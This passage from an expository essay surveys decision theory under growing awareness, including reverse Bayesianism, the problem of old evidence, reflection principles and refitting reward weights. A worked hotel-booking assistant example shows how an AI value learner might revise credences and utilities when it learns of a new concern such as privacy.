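Statisticians usually take θ and α as given, but Schipper's *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2022) derives them from an agent's bets. An agent cannot bet on a species she has never heard of, but she can bet that the second animal will be of a different species from the first. Suppose she cares only about expected money and values a $1 ticket on that event at z dollars. Then z = θ/(1 + θ), so θ = z/(1 − z). A price of 50 cents gives θ = 1, and 20 cents gives θ = 0.25.

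Schipper also proves which betting patterns correspond to the rule. For the version with θ alone, the value of a bet on something new may depend only on the number of draws so far, while the value of a bet on a known kind may also depend on how often that kind has come up. A designer who finds these conditions unreasonable for guests' concerns has a reason to reject the rule. The rule also agrees with reverse Bayesianism, because the ratios between the probabilities of known kinds stay the same when a new kind appears, but it also gives the new kind a probability, which reverse Bayesianism leaves open.

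### When the record is a poor guide

Both versions assume partition exchangeability, which means that the probability of a sequence doesn't depend on the order in which new and familiar items appear. For three guests, the chance that only the first two share a concern must equal the chance that only the last two do. Schipper defends this assumption for cases where the sampling procedure stays the same between draws. He adds that the agent's beliefs concern only whether something new appears, so the content of the new item cannot overturn them.

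Moral and social concerns often don't meet these conditions. New technology creates concerns that earlier guests could not have had. One complaint about data sales may prompt others to think about tracking or consent, so discoveries come in clusters. The count also depends on whether the designer treats data sales and tracking as one concern or two.

Suppose the first seven guests cared only about price, and the last two, who booked after a news story about hotels selling data, each raised a new concern. With θ = 1, the rule gives a 0.1 chance that the next guest will raise another new concern, the same as if the two new concerns had come first. But the rule doesn't determine where the count should start, and if the designer restarts it at the news story, n is 2 and the chance is one in three.

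Steele and Stefánsson argue that people can learn to recognise situations where their awareness is likely to grow, even if they can't predict what they will become aware of. In their example, the history of innovation suggests that carbon capture, as a radical new technology, will have consequences nobody has foreseen. A designer should likewise prefer a short record from similar circumstances to a long record from before the circumstances changed.

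### Scoring old evidence again

Once "privacy" has a starting weight, the assistant can ask how far Alice's recorded choice supports it. Glymour argued that Bayesians cannot do this. Einstein supported general relativity in 1915 by showing that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for more than half a century. *Ambiguity aversion, modern Bayesianism and small worlds* quotes Glymour's argument that such evidence cannot raise the probability of a theory. If an agent is already certain of evidence e, then P(e) = 1 and P(e | T) = 1 for any theory T, so

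P(T | e) = P(T) × P(e | T) / P(e) = P(T).

This is known as the problem of old evidence. Earman drew attention to the problem of new theories, which Wenmackers and Romeijn consider more basic. Before anyone thinks of T, the agent has no P(T) for the evidence to raise. They therefore find Daniel Garber's popular 1983 answer to Glymour incomplete. Garber proposed that what confirms the theory is the discovery that it implies the old evidence, but that discovery can change a credence in T only if the agent already has one.

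Their own solution is to assign the prior retroactively and use the probability each hypothesis gave the evidence before that evidence was observed. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) adds that Glymour considered a single theory, whereas Bayesian analysis usually compares rivals. You may be certain that John won a lottery and still ask how probable his win was if the draw was fair and how probable it was if he cheated. According to *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025), the statistician Dennis Lindley called the general procedure "extending the conversation". The researcher adds the new model and recalculates, which leaves the ratios between the old models' probabilities unchanged.

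Suppose the hotel assistant gives "privacy" the whole reserve of 0.1. The two original credences then shrink from 0.5 to 0.45 each, and the assistant multiplies each of the three credences by the probability of Alice's choice under that hypothesis.

| Reward hypothesis | Starting weight | Probability of Alice's choice | Product | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.500 |
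| Comfort | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.333 |
| Privacy | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.167 |

The products add up to 0.54, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The one-sixth used for "privacy" in earlier sections comes from this calculation, and it made booking hotel X worth 5. If the assistant had inserted "privacy" at 0.1 after Alice's choice without rescoring it, the booking would have seemed worth 10.2.

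### Hypotheses made to fit

Rescoring is risky if someone invented the hypothesis to explain the same evidence. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* warns that a theory built partly from old data may overfit them, leading people to overestimate how probable the theory made those data. In the hotel example, the 0.9 is sound if it comes from other guests known to protect their data, but suspect if the designer chose it because Alice picked the independent hotel. If the true figure were 0.6, the credence in "privacy" would be only 0.118.

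The designer can also count the evidence twice by letting it influence the starting weight. Suppose Alice's choice makes "privacy" seem plausible, so the designer starts it at 0.167 and then multiplies by 0.9 for the same choice. The credence rises to 0.265, which is enough to cancel the booking. To avoid this, the designer should set the starting weight using only information available without Alice's choice.

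*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and De Heide, 2021) shows that the danger affects Wenmackers and Romeijn's method as a whole. Under standard conditions, a Bayesian whose list includes the truth will eventually make predictions that match it. The open-minded version loses this guarantee, because people could keep proposing false hypotheses that fit all the past data. Sterkenburg and De Heide restore a version of the guarantee by limiting the priors of new hypotheses and making old evidence neutral, which means assigning a new hypothesis the same likelihood on past data that the agent's own earlier predictions gave that data.

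The assistant originally gave Alice's choice a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. If it also sets the likelihood of that choice under "privacy" to 0.5, the credence of "privacy" stays at 0.1, and only her later choices can raise it. This is a sensible precaution if the hypothesis was tailored to her record. But the same rule would prevent Mercury's orbit from counting as evidence for general relativity, so it is too strict when the likelihood has an independent basis.

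### A prior over every computable hypothesis

In theory, an agent could avoid new hypotheses by starting with all of them. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes a universal prior, based on Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s. It gives each computable hypothesis H a weight of 2^(−K(H)), where K(H) is the length in bits of the shortest program that expresses H. A hypothesis that seems new to a person was already included, so the agent can give it this weight and update on all the past evidence.

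The prior also offers some protection against hypotheses made to fit the data. Suppose a hypothesis lists the outcomes of ten two-way choices. It gives those outcomes 1,024 times the probability that a coin toss would, but the list adds about ten bits to its length, which cuts its prior probability by roughly the same factor. A shorter hypothesis that predicted the choices equally well would end up with a much higher credence.

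Suppose the hotel assistant's programs for "price" and "comfort" are equally long, and its program for "privacy" is three bits longer. "Privacy" then gets one-eighth of the weight of either rival, or 0.059 of the total. Alice's choice raises this to 0.10, and the assistant should book. But in a programming language with a built-in notion of personal data, "privacy" might need no extra bits. All three hypotheses would then start at one-third, and Alice's choice would raise "privacy" to 0.47, so the assistant should cancel. The choice of language matters less as evidence accumulates, but the assistant has only one recorded choice from Alice.

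No real machine could use the universal prior exactly. Some programs run forever, and no general method can identify them all, so no program can calculate K(H) for every hypothesis. There are also more than a billion programs of just 30 bits. A machine can test only a limited number of programs for a limited time, so it may later find a hypothesis it had not tried. It then has to assign that hypothesis a starting weight and rescore the old evidence, as the hotel assistant did. The universal prior offers a way to choose that weight.

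### How much the starting weight matters

If "privacy" has starting weight q, its credence after Alice's recorded choice is 0.9q / (0.5 + 0.4q). The 0.5 is the probability that the old hypotheses together assigned to her choice.

| Starting weight of "privacy" | Credence after Alice's choice | Expected value of booking X |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.018 | 16.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.087 | 11.3 |
| 0.10 | 0.167 | 5.0 |
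| 0.20 | 0.310 | −6.2 |
| 0.30 | 0.435 | −16.0 |

The assistant should book if the starting weight is below one-seventh (about 0.14). For the nine-guest record, the species-sampling rules gave a weight of 0.1 with θ = 1, which is below this threshold, and 0.2 when α = 0.5 was added, which is above it. Neither figure is clearly wrong, so a designer who reports only one would make the decision look more secure than it is. It would be better to calculate the decision across the plausible range of weights and, if it changes, treat that as a reason to get more evidence.

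Fresh evidence can quickly make the starting weight less important. Suppose Alice now makes the ten extra bookings described earlier. "Privacy" predicts them nearly 290 times as well as random clicking, the best explanation among the old hypotheses. Even with a starting weight of 0.01, "privacy" would then have a credence of about 0.84.

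## Extending preferences to new outcomes

The hotel assistant now has credences of 0.5 in "price", 0.333 in "comfort" and 0.167 in "privacy". Its decision about hotel X also depends on the value of −60 for a guest who cares about privacy. To set such a value, the assistant would have to place the new outcome on a scale it built before it knew about data sales, and decide which of its old preferences to keep.

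### Attitudes to known risks

Economists use "lottery" for any option whose outcomes have known probabilities. Suppose the assistant values no booking at 0, a cheap room at 10 and a comfortable room at 30. It is then indifferent between a cheap room for certain and a one-in-three chance of a comfortable room, with no booking otherwise. Karni and Vierø's axiom of invariant risk preferences requires an agent to rank lotteries over the old outcomes in the same way as its awareness grows, whatever acts are available. Under this axiom, for example, hearing of a third hotel should not make the assistant take more or less risk to get a comfortable room.

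This axiom may still be objectionable even though Dominiak and Tserenjigmid found it redundant. Because it follows from Karni and Vierø's other axioms, anyone who rejects it must also reject one of them.

The ranking of lotteries determines utilities except for the choice of a zero and a unit. The assistant can therefore keep its 0, 10 and 30 and use another lottery to place the new outcome. Suppose Alice would be indifferent between no booking and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of a comfortable room and a one-third chance of a stay at which the hotel sells her data. That stay is then worth −60, because 2/3 × 30 = 1/3 × 60. The axiom keeps the old utilities fixed for this comparison, but Alice has to supply the comparison.

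### Testing the assumption

In *Does Exposure to Unawareness Affect Risk Preferences?*, Ma and Schipper (2017) tested whether people's attitudes to risk stay the same after they discover outcomes they had not known about. The 437 participants each made 48 choices between a lottery and a sure payment, in three phases of 16. The sure payments ran from $9 to $16.50. In the first and last phases, everyone faced the same lottery, which paid between $0 and $21 and was worth $13.39 on average. In the middle phase, they faced another lottery, which could pay $0, $8, $14, $20 or $25, and five groups received different information about it.

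| Group | Information about the middle lottery |
|---|---|
| Control | All five payments and how likely each was |
| Unaware | Only the top three payments, with no hint of others |
| Aware of a known gap | The top three payments and two columns of question marks |
| Aware of an unknown gap | The top three payments and a sign that there were more |
| Ambiguity | All five payments, but not how likely the lowest two were |

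When a hidden payment came up, the screen announced a surprise and listed that payment from then on. The researchers described the payments' relative likelihoods as ratios, because probabilities that didn't add up to 1 would have revealed that some payments were hidden.

They then compared the sure amounts that people considered as good as the lottery in the first and last phases. The amounts did not differ significantly between the unaware groups and the control group, either in the last phase alone or in the change from the first phase. The only significant difference was among the 138 participants who chose consistently in both phases, where the ambiguity group's valuations changed by about 50 cents relative to the control group's. But the ambiguity group had known every possible payment from the start, so this result doesn't bear on unawareness.

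Schipper had expected the assumption to fail. He and Ma designed a test in which a failure would be strong evidence against it and a pass only weak evidence for it. They tested one lottery, and the surprises were small sums of money that participants could not lose. Even in the last phase, only about 60% of participants chose consistently, which makes small effects hard to detect. Ma and Schipper also cite field studies in which people became more risk-averse after exposure to violence or war.

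An earlier laboratory experiment by Mengel, Tsakas and Vostroknutov did find that people were more cautious after facing lotteries with hidden information. Ma and Schipper suspect the design explains this. The early lotteries had seven outcomes and the later ones only two, so participants may have thought the later ones also involved hidden information.

*Unawareness and risk taking* (Araujo and Piermont, 2023) reports an online experiment that exposed people to unawareness through a task whose solutions were hard to find but easy to check. Exposure alone did not change how much risk people took in a lottery. But participants in the conditions with more unawareness were more averse to risk when the lottery had the same setting as the task than when it had a neutral description. The control group showed no such difference. *Unawareness and risk* (Augusto de Araujo and Piermont, 2019) lists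 the two descriptions of the lottery as the experiment's main treatments.

This could mean that attitudes to risk depend on the setting. Or participants may have stopped believing the stated odds in a setting that had already surprised them, in which case their attitude to known risks may not have changed. Either way, a designer who wants to place "hotel sells my data" on Alice's scale should word the question carefully. If she has just learned about data sales, she may answer a question about hotel bookings more cautiously than one that describes the same gamble in neutral terms.

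### Revising utilities and probabilities together

Karni and Vierø take lotteries with known probabilities as given, and in their model a growth in awareness changes only credences. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, does without given probabilities and lets utilities change too. He also allows awareness to shrink or shift, for instance when a new description of a problem draws attention to different features. Six axioms about preferences characterise an agent who maximises expected utility at each level of awareness and follows three rules when moving between levels:

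1. The utilities of outcomes that survive the change are rescaled together: U′ = aU + b, with a greater than zero.
2. The probabilities of events that survive are all multiplied by the same factor.
3. Enough events keep exactly the same probability throughout to serve as objective risks, as tosses of a fair coin might.

Rule 2 is close to reverse Bayesianism. Rule 1 lets the numbers change but not the comparisons between gambles. With a = 0.5 and b = 5, for example, the assistant's 0 for no booking, 10 for a cheap room and 30 for a comfortable room become 5, 10 and 20. The step from a cheap room to a comfortable one is still twice the step from no booking to a cheap room.

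Rescaling is harmless only if the assistant rescales all the values. On the original scale, booking X is worth 5 and doing nothing is worth 0. If the new outcome is rescaled from −60 to −25 along with the other values, booking is worth 7.5 and doing nothing is worth 5, so booking is still better. But if the assistant rescaled its old values and then added the new outcome at −60, booking would seem to be worth only about 1.7, and the assistant would wrongly do nothing.

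Dietrich shows that no choice of scales can always avoid utility revision. In an invented example, a guest thinks about two kinds of room at a time and compares each with staying at home, which is worth 0. When she thinks about price and comfort, a comfortable room is worth twice as much as a cheap one. When she thinks about price and privacy, a private room is worth twice as much as a cheap one. But when she thinks about comfort and privacy, a private room is worth three times as much as a comfortable one. No fixed scale fits all three comparisons, because the first two imply that private and comfortable rooms are equally good. She still obeys rule 1, because any two of these occasions share only one kind of room and staying at home, and she always ranks those two options the same way.

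The hotel assistant doesn't have this problem as long as it adds outcomes without dropping or splitting any. It has a harder problem when an outcome splits. In one of Dietrich's examples, an act makes someone rich if a coin lands heads, and may also make him sick in cold weather. If he considers only wealth, "rich" is a single outcome. Once he also considers health, it splits into "rich and healthy" and "rich and sick". "Rich" is no longer one of his outcomes, so rule 1 doesn't determine the utilities of the two new ones. Similarly, "comfortable room" may split according to whether the hotel sells data, and its old value of 30 may not be right for either version.

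### When the ranking of actions can reverse

An agent's ranking of its available actions can change when new outcomes appear, even if every old outcome remains and its attitudes to known risks stay the same. Chambers and Hayashi (2018) prove in *Reverse Bayesianism: A Comment* that Karni and Vierø's theory permits arbitrary reversals in this ranking, even if an observer can work out exactly how the agent ranks the outcomes.

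Suppose a booking at hotel X or hotel Y can please Alice, which is worth 10, or annoy her, which is worth 0. The assistant gives X a 0.7 chance of pleasing her and Y a 0.4 chance, so it prefers X, whose expected value is 7, to Y, whose expected value is 4. It then discovers that a hotel can leak her data, which is worth −60. It gives the new possibilities a total credence of 0.1 and multiplies all its old credences by 0.9, which keeps their ratios.

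| Where the new 0.1 goes | Value of X | Value of Y | Better hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| X leaks her data and Y pleases her | 0.3 | 4.6 | Y |
| Y leaks her data and X pleases her | 7.3 | −2.4 | X |

Both rows obey the ratio rule and rank pleasing Alice above annoying her, and annoying her above leaking her data. In the first row, any credence above about 0.04 would reverse the choice.

Karni and Vierø had themselves noted that a new consequence can change the ranking of acts, and can even make two acts rank differently when they had the same consequences in every old state. This is consistent with their axioms. A bet on the old states still pays the same, so its ranking needn't change. The ranking of booking hotel X can change because the discovery adds to its possible outcomes.

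Schipper replies that Chambers and Hayashi's criticism is aimed at the structure of the state spaces in Karni and Vierø's theory, not at reverse Bayesianism. The reversal in the example comes entirely from the states that the new consequence adds, and the ratio rule doesn't restrict the credences assigned to those states.

The reply's defense of the ratio rule works, but the assistant still has to choose a hotel. The theorem shows that the rule helps little with that choice without more information about which hotels might leak data. For example, if the assistant knows that both hotels have the same data policy, and that the policy is unrelated to which hotel Alice would otherwise like, the discovery gives the assistant no reason to switch from X to Y.

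### Predicting one's own later opinions

An agent who expects her awareness to grow can consider in advance how that growth might change her mind. Steele and Stefánsson propose two principles for this, Awareness Reflection and Preference Awareness Reflection. Both apply only when she expects to become more aware and to change in no other way.

Awareness Reflection concerns credences. It requires that if she supposes her later credence in A will be r, her credence in A on that supposition should also be r. If she can list the sets of credences she might have later, P1+, P2+ and so on, it follows that her present credence should be their average, weighted by how likely she thinks each set is:

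P(A) = P(P1+) × P1+(A) + P(P2+) × P2+(A) + …

In Steele and Stefánsson's example, you are deciding whether to go to the beach. You give sunny weather a credence of 0.4, cloudy weather 0.4 and some kind of weather you haven't thought of 0.2. You expect that once you identify that kind of weather, your credences in sun and cloud will be either 0.6 and 0.2 or 0.2 and 0.6, with equal probability. Your expected future credence in each is 0.4, the same as your current credence, so you satisfy the principle. But you are certain to break the ratio rule, because you now consider sun and cloud equally likely and will later consider one three times as likely as the other.

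Someone who breaks Awareness Reflection will accept a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose you give a 0.5 chance to your later credence in sun being 0.4, but if you suppose that this will happen, your present credence in sun is 0.6. You would consider these three bets fair:

- For $30, a ticket that pays $100 if your later credence is 0.4 and it is sunny.
- For $30, a ticket that pays $60 if your later credence is not 0.4.
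- For $10, a ticket that pays $20 if your later credence is 0.4.

You have spent $70. If your later credence is not 0.4, you get back $60 and lose $10. If it is 0.4, you get $20 from the third ticket, and the bookmaker offers you another $40 for a promise to pay $100 if it is sunny. You now consider that fair too. The first ticket covers the promise, so you lose $10 whatever the weather.

The argument works only if you have credences about your later credences. Steele and Stefánsson point out that you can have these without knowing what you will become aware of. Like Pettigrew's similar averaging requirement, the principle is still undemanding, because it limits what you predict and not what you later do. A designer could make it more useful by recording the expected changes in advance, so that nobody can invent a balancing possibility afterwards.

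Preference Awareness Reflection rules out predicting that more awareness will reverse your ranking of two actions. If you prefer the beach now but expect to prefer staying at home once you know about the weather possibility you are now overlooking, you should be willing to pay to remove the option of staying at home. Steele and Stefánsson consider this irrational because you would be paying to decide with less information.

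"Predict" here means "expect on average", so a probable reversal need not break the principle. Suppose the assistant values a booking at 18 because it thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the booking will later seem worth −2 and a 0.4 chance that it will seem worth 48. The assistant will probably change its mind, but the average is still 18, so it is right to prefer booking to doing nothing if it has to decide now. If it can wait without losing anything, waiting is better, because it will then book only in the good case, for an expected value of 0.4 × 48 = 19.2.

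### Experiences that change what one values

A reasonable agent can break both principles if she expects something besides her awareness to change. A mind-altering drug might leave her aware of more possibilities but worse at judging them. Steele and Stefánsson also discuss the transformative experiences described by Laurie Paul (2014). Such an experience may replace a person's way of forming beliefs, or change her basic values so much that she is, in a loose sense, no longer the same person. In that case, she has no general reason to adopt the opinions she expects to have afterwards.

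In another of their cases, a father who remembers the sleepless nights with his toddlers has a vasectomy because he expects to be tempted later to have another child. He goes out of his way to limit his future choices, as the person who rules out staying at home would. But his choice may be rational, because he expects his memory of caring for small children to fade.

These exceptions are reasonable, but they make the principles hard to enforce. Steele and Stefánsson hold that a change in credence does not by itself reveal whether the agent has stayed the same in the relevant sense. Someone who predicts an awkward reversal could therefore always call the experience transformative. An overseer would do better to examine what is expected to cause the reversal. An assistant expected to cancel a booking because it will have read the hotel's data policy has a reason to cancel now, but one expected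 to cancel because someone will have retrained it to favour a rival hotel chain does not.

Paul also doubts that people can value outcomes they have never experienced, except for the value of discovering what they are like. Steele and Stefánsson are less sceptical. They imagine a policymaker considering solar radiation management, a technique for cooling the planet. She prefers using it in every scenario she can describe, but still decides against it. She may reasonably give "something I haven't thought of" a low value, because the unforeseen effects of major technologies have often been harmful. Preference Awareness Reflection implies that her present valuation should include this pessimism, so she should not value the project highly now while expecting to value it less once she knows more.

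### Splitting an option before choosing

An agent that becomes aware of more possibilities can also find better ways to carry out an option. A theorem from November 2025 concerns this "value refinement", in which an agent examines an act more closely and revises the act's value before acting. The theorem builds on the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which acts are propositions that the agent can make true, and have credences and utilities like any other proposition.

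Suppose an act A has utility U0(A), and the agent can split it into two versions by a distinction she hasn't yet considered. She doesn't know what the distinction will be, but she has credences about what she will find. Let u1 and u2 be the utilities she will give the two versions, and let q be the probability she will give to the first version, on the assumption that she does A. The theorem requires that

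U0(A) = E[q × u1 + (1 − q) × u2],

where E is the average over everything she thinks she might find. Her present value for the act must equal the value she expects to give it after closer examination. This is a reflection principle for the value of an act, and it allows the examination to change the probability of A as well.

Under this condition, refining an act that is currently among her best has positive expected value, as long as the agent is uncertain about what she will find. The better of two versions is worth at least as much as any average of them, and worth more if their values differ and both have positive probability. The uncertainty assumption ensures that an exact tie between u1 and u2 has zero probability. The expected value of the better version is therefore higher than U0(A), which was already the best available. Her other options can only add to this, since she can still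 choose one of them if both versions turn out worse.

Suppose that booking a certain hotel is worth 10. An assistant then notices that the booking form has a box for refusing data sharing. The booking is worth 16 with the box ticked and 4 without, and the assistant would otherwise have been equally likely to tick it or leave it. The average is still 10, but the assistant can now choose the version worth 16. Refining the outcome in this way gains 6 if no other option is worth more than 10. If another hotel is worth 13, the gain is only 3, and if another is worth 18, there is no gain.

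The assistant would not know these figures beforehand. If it assigns a 0.5 chance to finding versions worth 16 and 4, and a 0.5 chance to finding that the distinction makes no difference, the expected gain is 3. Refining also takes time, so a companion to the theorem covers cases where each refinement subtracts a fixed amount from the gain and successive gains shrink towards zero. The agent should continue as long as the next expected gain is at least that amount. With expected gains of 6, 3 and 1.5 and a deduction of 2 per refinement, the agent should refine twice, for a net gain of 5.

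Refinement can also help when an agent cannot decide how to weigh two values. Suppose hotel X is cheap but sells guests' data, while hotel Y is expensive but protects it. If X has a free opt-out that protects data as well as Y does, booking X with the opt-out is better on price and no worse on privacy. The assistant then doesn't need to know how much Alice would pay for privacy. The theory shows only that refinement can resolve such a conflict, not that it always will.

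### What the theorem assumes

To gain from the distinction itself, the agent must be able to choose between the versions. Suppose a clerk at the hotel decides whether to share the data, with equal probability, and the assistant cannot find out beforehand. The booking is still worth 10, so the assistant gains nothing by knowing about the distinction. If it can find out before booking and has an alternative worth 9, it will book in the good case, which is worth 16, and take the alternative in the bad one. The average is (16 + 9)/2 = 12.5, a gain of 2.5, but this is the ordinary value of information.

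The averaging condition is also doubtful for a value learner, because it prevents the agent from expecting closer examination to lower the value of an act on average. An assistant that has only considered price and comfort may have left out mostly drawbacks. Suppose it values a booking at 10, while its designer expects the two versions to be worth 6 and 0, with equal probability. After refining, the best version is worth only 6, so by its old valuation the assistant seems to have lost 4. But the unrefined booking was only ever worth 3, the average of the two versions. If another hotel is worth 8, refining leads the assistant to choose that one instead, which is a gain of 5. When the condition fails in this way, examining the options can be even more useful than the theorem implies.

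The theorem measures the gain by the utilities the agent has after refining. This is reasonable if she has only noticed something that matters to her. But if the examination changes her basic values, the version worth 16 may be better only by her new values. The theorem therefore needs the same exception that Steele and Stefánsson make for transformative experiences.

The theory treats discovering a new act as refining a catch-all, "some act I haven't thought of". But the theorem guarantees a gain only when the refined act is currently among the best. The assistant cannot book "some hotel I haven't thought of" until it has found one, so it is unclear what it would mean for that option to be among the best. Searching for new hotels may still be worthwhile, depending on what the assistant expects to find.

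### Probability times utility

One definition in the theory conflicts with the theorem. To describe how an agent would estimate the value of refining, the theory ranks acts by V(A) = P(A) × U(A), the act's probability multiplied by its utility. In Jeffrey's theory, P(A) is the agent's credence that she will perform the act, so this ranking favours whatever she already expects to do. An act worth 10 that she is 90% sure she will perform scores 9, while an act worth 20 that she is 10% sure she will perform scores 2, so she would choose the worse act.

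The ranking also gives the wrong answer for the booking form. Suppose the booking worth 10 has a probability of 0.8, so V is 8. After the split, each version has a probability of 0.4, so the version worth 16 scores 6.4 and the version worth 4 scores 1.6. The best score falls from 8 to 6.4, so refining appears to lose 1.6, although the agent can now get 16 instead of 10.

Bolker's representation theorem uses the product of probability and utility because the products for two incompatible propositions can be added. Here, 6.4 and 1.6 add up to the original 8. But the agent should choose between acts by their utilities, and to get an act's utility she has to divide its product by its probability. The theorem itself compares utilities, so this problem doesn't affect it. A designer calculating the value of refining should use utilities throughout.

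In the main hotel example, booking X is worth 5 when "privacy" has a credence of one-sixth. Suppose the assistant discovers that X has a free opt-out that raises X's value under "privacy" from −60 to 0. Booking with the opt-out is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.333 × 30 + 0.167 × 0 = 15. The extra 10 doesn't depend on the averaging condition, because the assistant had valued X on the assumption that the hotel would sell the data. The gain also doesn't require certainty about what Alice wants, since the opt-out is no worse under "price" or "comfort" and much better under "privacy".

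## Learning the reward again from past human choices

The hotel assistant had one recorded choice to rescore, and each of its hypotheses involved a single concern. Many value learners instead describe an outcome by several features, such as comfort and price, and learn a weight for each from a long record of choices. When a designer adds a feature, the learner has to relearn the old weights as well as find the new one, because the old weights may already include part of the new feature's effect.

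### How choices reveal weights

A typical learner values option i as

R(i) = w₁f₁(i) + w₂f₂(i) + …,

where f₁(i) is the amount of the first feature in option i and w₁ is its weight. Under the Boltzmann model, the chance that a person picks option i is proportional to e^(β × R(i)), so with two options, A and B,

ln(P(A) / P(B)) = β × (R(A) − R(B)).

If β is 1 and A is worth 1 more than B, the person picks A about 73% of the time. Doubling β has the same effect as doubling every weight, so we cannot tell from choices alone whether a person chooses carefully or has strong preferences. The following example sets β to 1.

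Suppose the assistant has a record of 100 bookings in which Alice chose between a comfortable hotel and a plain one at the same price. In each booking, exactly one of the two hotels sold its guests' data.

| Hotel that sold guests' data | Bookings | Times Alice took the comfortable hotel |
|---|---|---|
| The comfortable one | 80 | 22 |
| The plain one | 20 | 19 |
| Either | 100 | 41 |

An assistant that knows only about comfort uses the last row. It sets the weight of comfort to ln(41/59) = −0.36 and concludes that Alice slightly dislikes comfort. An assistant that also knows about privacy can use the first two rows separately:

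- comfort − privacy = ln(22/58) = −0.97
- comfort + privacy = ln(19/1) = 2.94

The solution gives weights of 0.99 for comfort and 1.96 for privacy, so Alice likes comfort but cares roughly twice as much about her data. The first assistant got the sign of the comfort weight wrong because the comfortable hotels usually sold data, so that weight also reflected her dislike of data sales.

Keeping the old weight and fitting only the new one doesn't solve the problem. With comfort fixed at −0.36, the best-fitting weight for privacy is 1.01, about half of what it should be. If Alice next chooses between two hotels that both protect data, this assistant predicts a 41% chance that she takes the comfortable one, compared with 73% if it refits both weights.

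The old weight can be wrong even if comfort and data policy are unrelated. Suppose the true weights are 1 for comfort and 2 for privacy, and the comfortable hotel sells data in half the bookings while the other hotel sells it in the rest. Alice then takes the comfortable hotel about 61% of the time, which gives a comfort-only weight of 0.45. This has the right sign but is too small, because her choices about privacy look like carelessness about comfort. The old weight would be safe to keep if the two hotels in every past booking had the same data policy, because privacy would then not have affected her choices.

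So after adding a feature, the learner should look up its value for every option in the record, recalculate the probability of every past choice and refit all the weights together. This is compatible with reverse Bayesianism if the learner applies that rule to reward hypotheses that specify every weight. For example, the credences in "comfort has weight 1 and privacy has weight 0" and "comfort has weight 2 and privacy has weight 0" can keep their old ratio. But "comfort has weight 1" on its own now covers many new hypotheses with different privacy weights, so its credence has to change with theirs.

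### An agent that learns new concepts from an expert

Refitting requires a record of the new feature's past values, which a learner may not have. Innes and colleagues designed an agent for this situation. In their example, the agent chooses how to grow barley each season, then sees the results and receives a numerical reward. It represents the task as a decision network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each effect. At first the network includes two actions (grain and fertiliser), two background conditions (soil type and rainfall) and a few outcomes such as yield and protein. It omits fungus, pesticide and bad publicity, which also matter.

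New concepts come from a simulated expert who knows the complete network. She gives advice when the agent has made enough poor decisions since her last message. For example, she may say that using pesticide and no fertiliser would have been better, which adds pesticide to the agent's list of actions. Each message introduces at most one new term, partly because the number of possible diagrams grows extremely fast with the number of variables.

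The agent also asks the expert questions. Two pieces of advice may seem to contradict each other because the agent cannot see how the two occasions differed, so it asks what was different. If two seasons match on everything the agent believes it cares about but bring different rewards, it asks what else it cares about. The expert might truthfully answer "bad publicity" without mentioning that the agent should also care about fungus outbreaks, so the agent may have to ask again.

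After each piece of evidence, the agent's network must meet two requirements. Consistency means that the diagram contains no loops, the probabilities obey the usual laws and the reward is a well-defined function. Satisfaction means that the network allows everything the evidence has shown to be possible, however rare. Many networks meet both requirements, so by default the agent prefers the simplest network that fits the evidence (minimality) and changes the old one as little as possible (conservativity).

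### What the agent does with its old evidence

Once the agent hears about fungus, it can check for it in later seasons but not in earlier ones. New actions are easier, because the agent assumes that it never used a treatment before hearing of it. For a hidden condition such as fungus, Innes and colleagues handle different parts of the old evidence differently.

For the arrows, the agent splits each old hypothesis about what causes an effect in two. The version that adds the new variable as a cause gets a small share of the old probability, 10% in the main experiments, and the original version keeps the rest. Suppose the agent gave 0.7 to "yield depends on grain" and 0.3 to "yield depends on grain and fertiliser". After it learns about fungus, these fall to 0.63 and 0.27, and the versions with fungus get 0.07 and 0.03. The ratio stays at 7 to 3 in both pairs, as reverse Bayesianism requires.

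In its probability tables, the agent replaces its counts of past seasons with a fixed number, K, of imaginary seasons in the same proportions. Suppose it has seen 1,000 seasons, including 400 in which grain A gave a good yield and 100 in which grain A gave a poor one. With K = 20, these become 8 and 2. If grain A then does well in only 3 of the next 10 seasons, the agent's estimate falls from 0.8 to (8 + 3)/(10 + 10) = 0.55. If it had kept the old counts, its estimate would still be about 0.79. Tables that include fungus start without any such counts, because the agent doesn't know how past yields varied with fungus.

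In each past season, the agent learned that some state with the observed features brings a certain reward, and this remains true when the agent adds a feature. The agent therefore looks for a new reward function that fits every past reward. If the evidence doesn't constrain a state's reward at all, the agent sets it to zero.

This part does not transfer directly to value learning. The farming agent receives a number after each action, and that number remains correct when a feature is added. The hotel assistant has to infer Alice's reward from her choices, so the weights it inferred may no longer be correct after a feature is added.

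### How well it worked

Innes and colleagues tested the agent on ten randomly generated problems, each with 21 yes-or-no variables and over two million possible states. Rewards ranged from 0 to 50. The agent started with one action and one outcome and learned from 3,000 pieces of evidence. They ran 100 simulations for each problem and measured policy error, the average reward lost by following the agent's final policy instead of the best one. The table gives results for the problems where the agent did best and worst.

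| Agent | Policy error, best problem | Policy error, worst problem |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Ignores evidence that its concepts are inadequate | 1.85 | 3.05 |
| Resets what it learned at each discovery | 0.78 | 1.44 |
| Knows all the variables from the start | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Keeping a summary of the old evidence was clearly better than resetting. The conservative agent also discovered more variables, an average of 19 compared with 17. But both agents deleted their old counts, so the experiment did not test rescoring the original evidence with the new variable filled in.

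The differences in total reward were smaller. On the best problem, the agent that reset earned as much as the main agent, and the one that ignored new concepts earned 0.7% less. More advice sometimes lowered total reward, because each message took the place of a trial. An expert with little tolerance for mistakes sent up to 15 times as many messages, and total reward fell from about 70,000 to 49,000.

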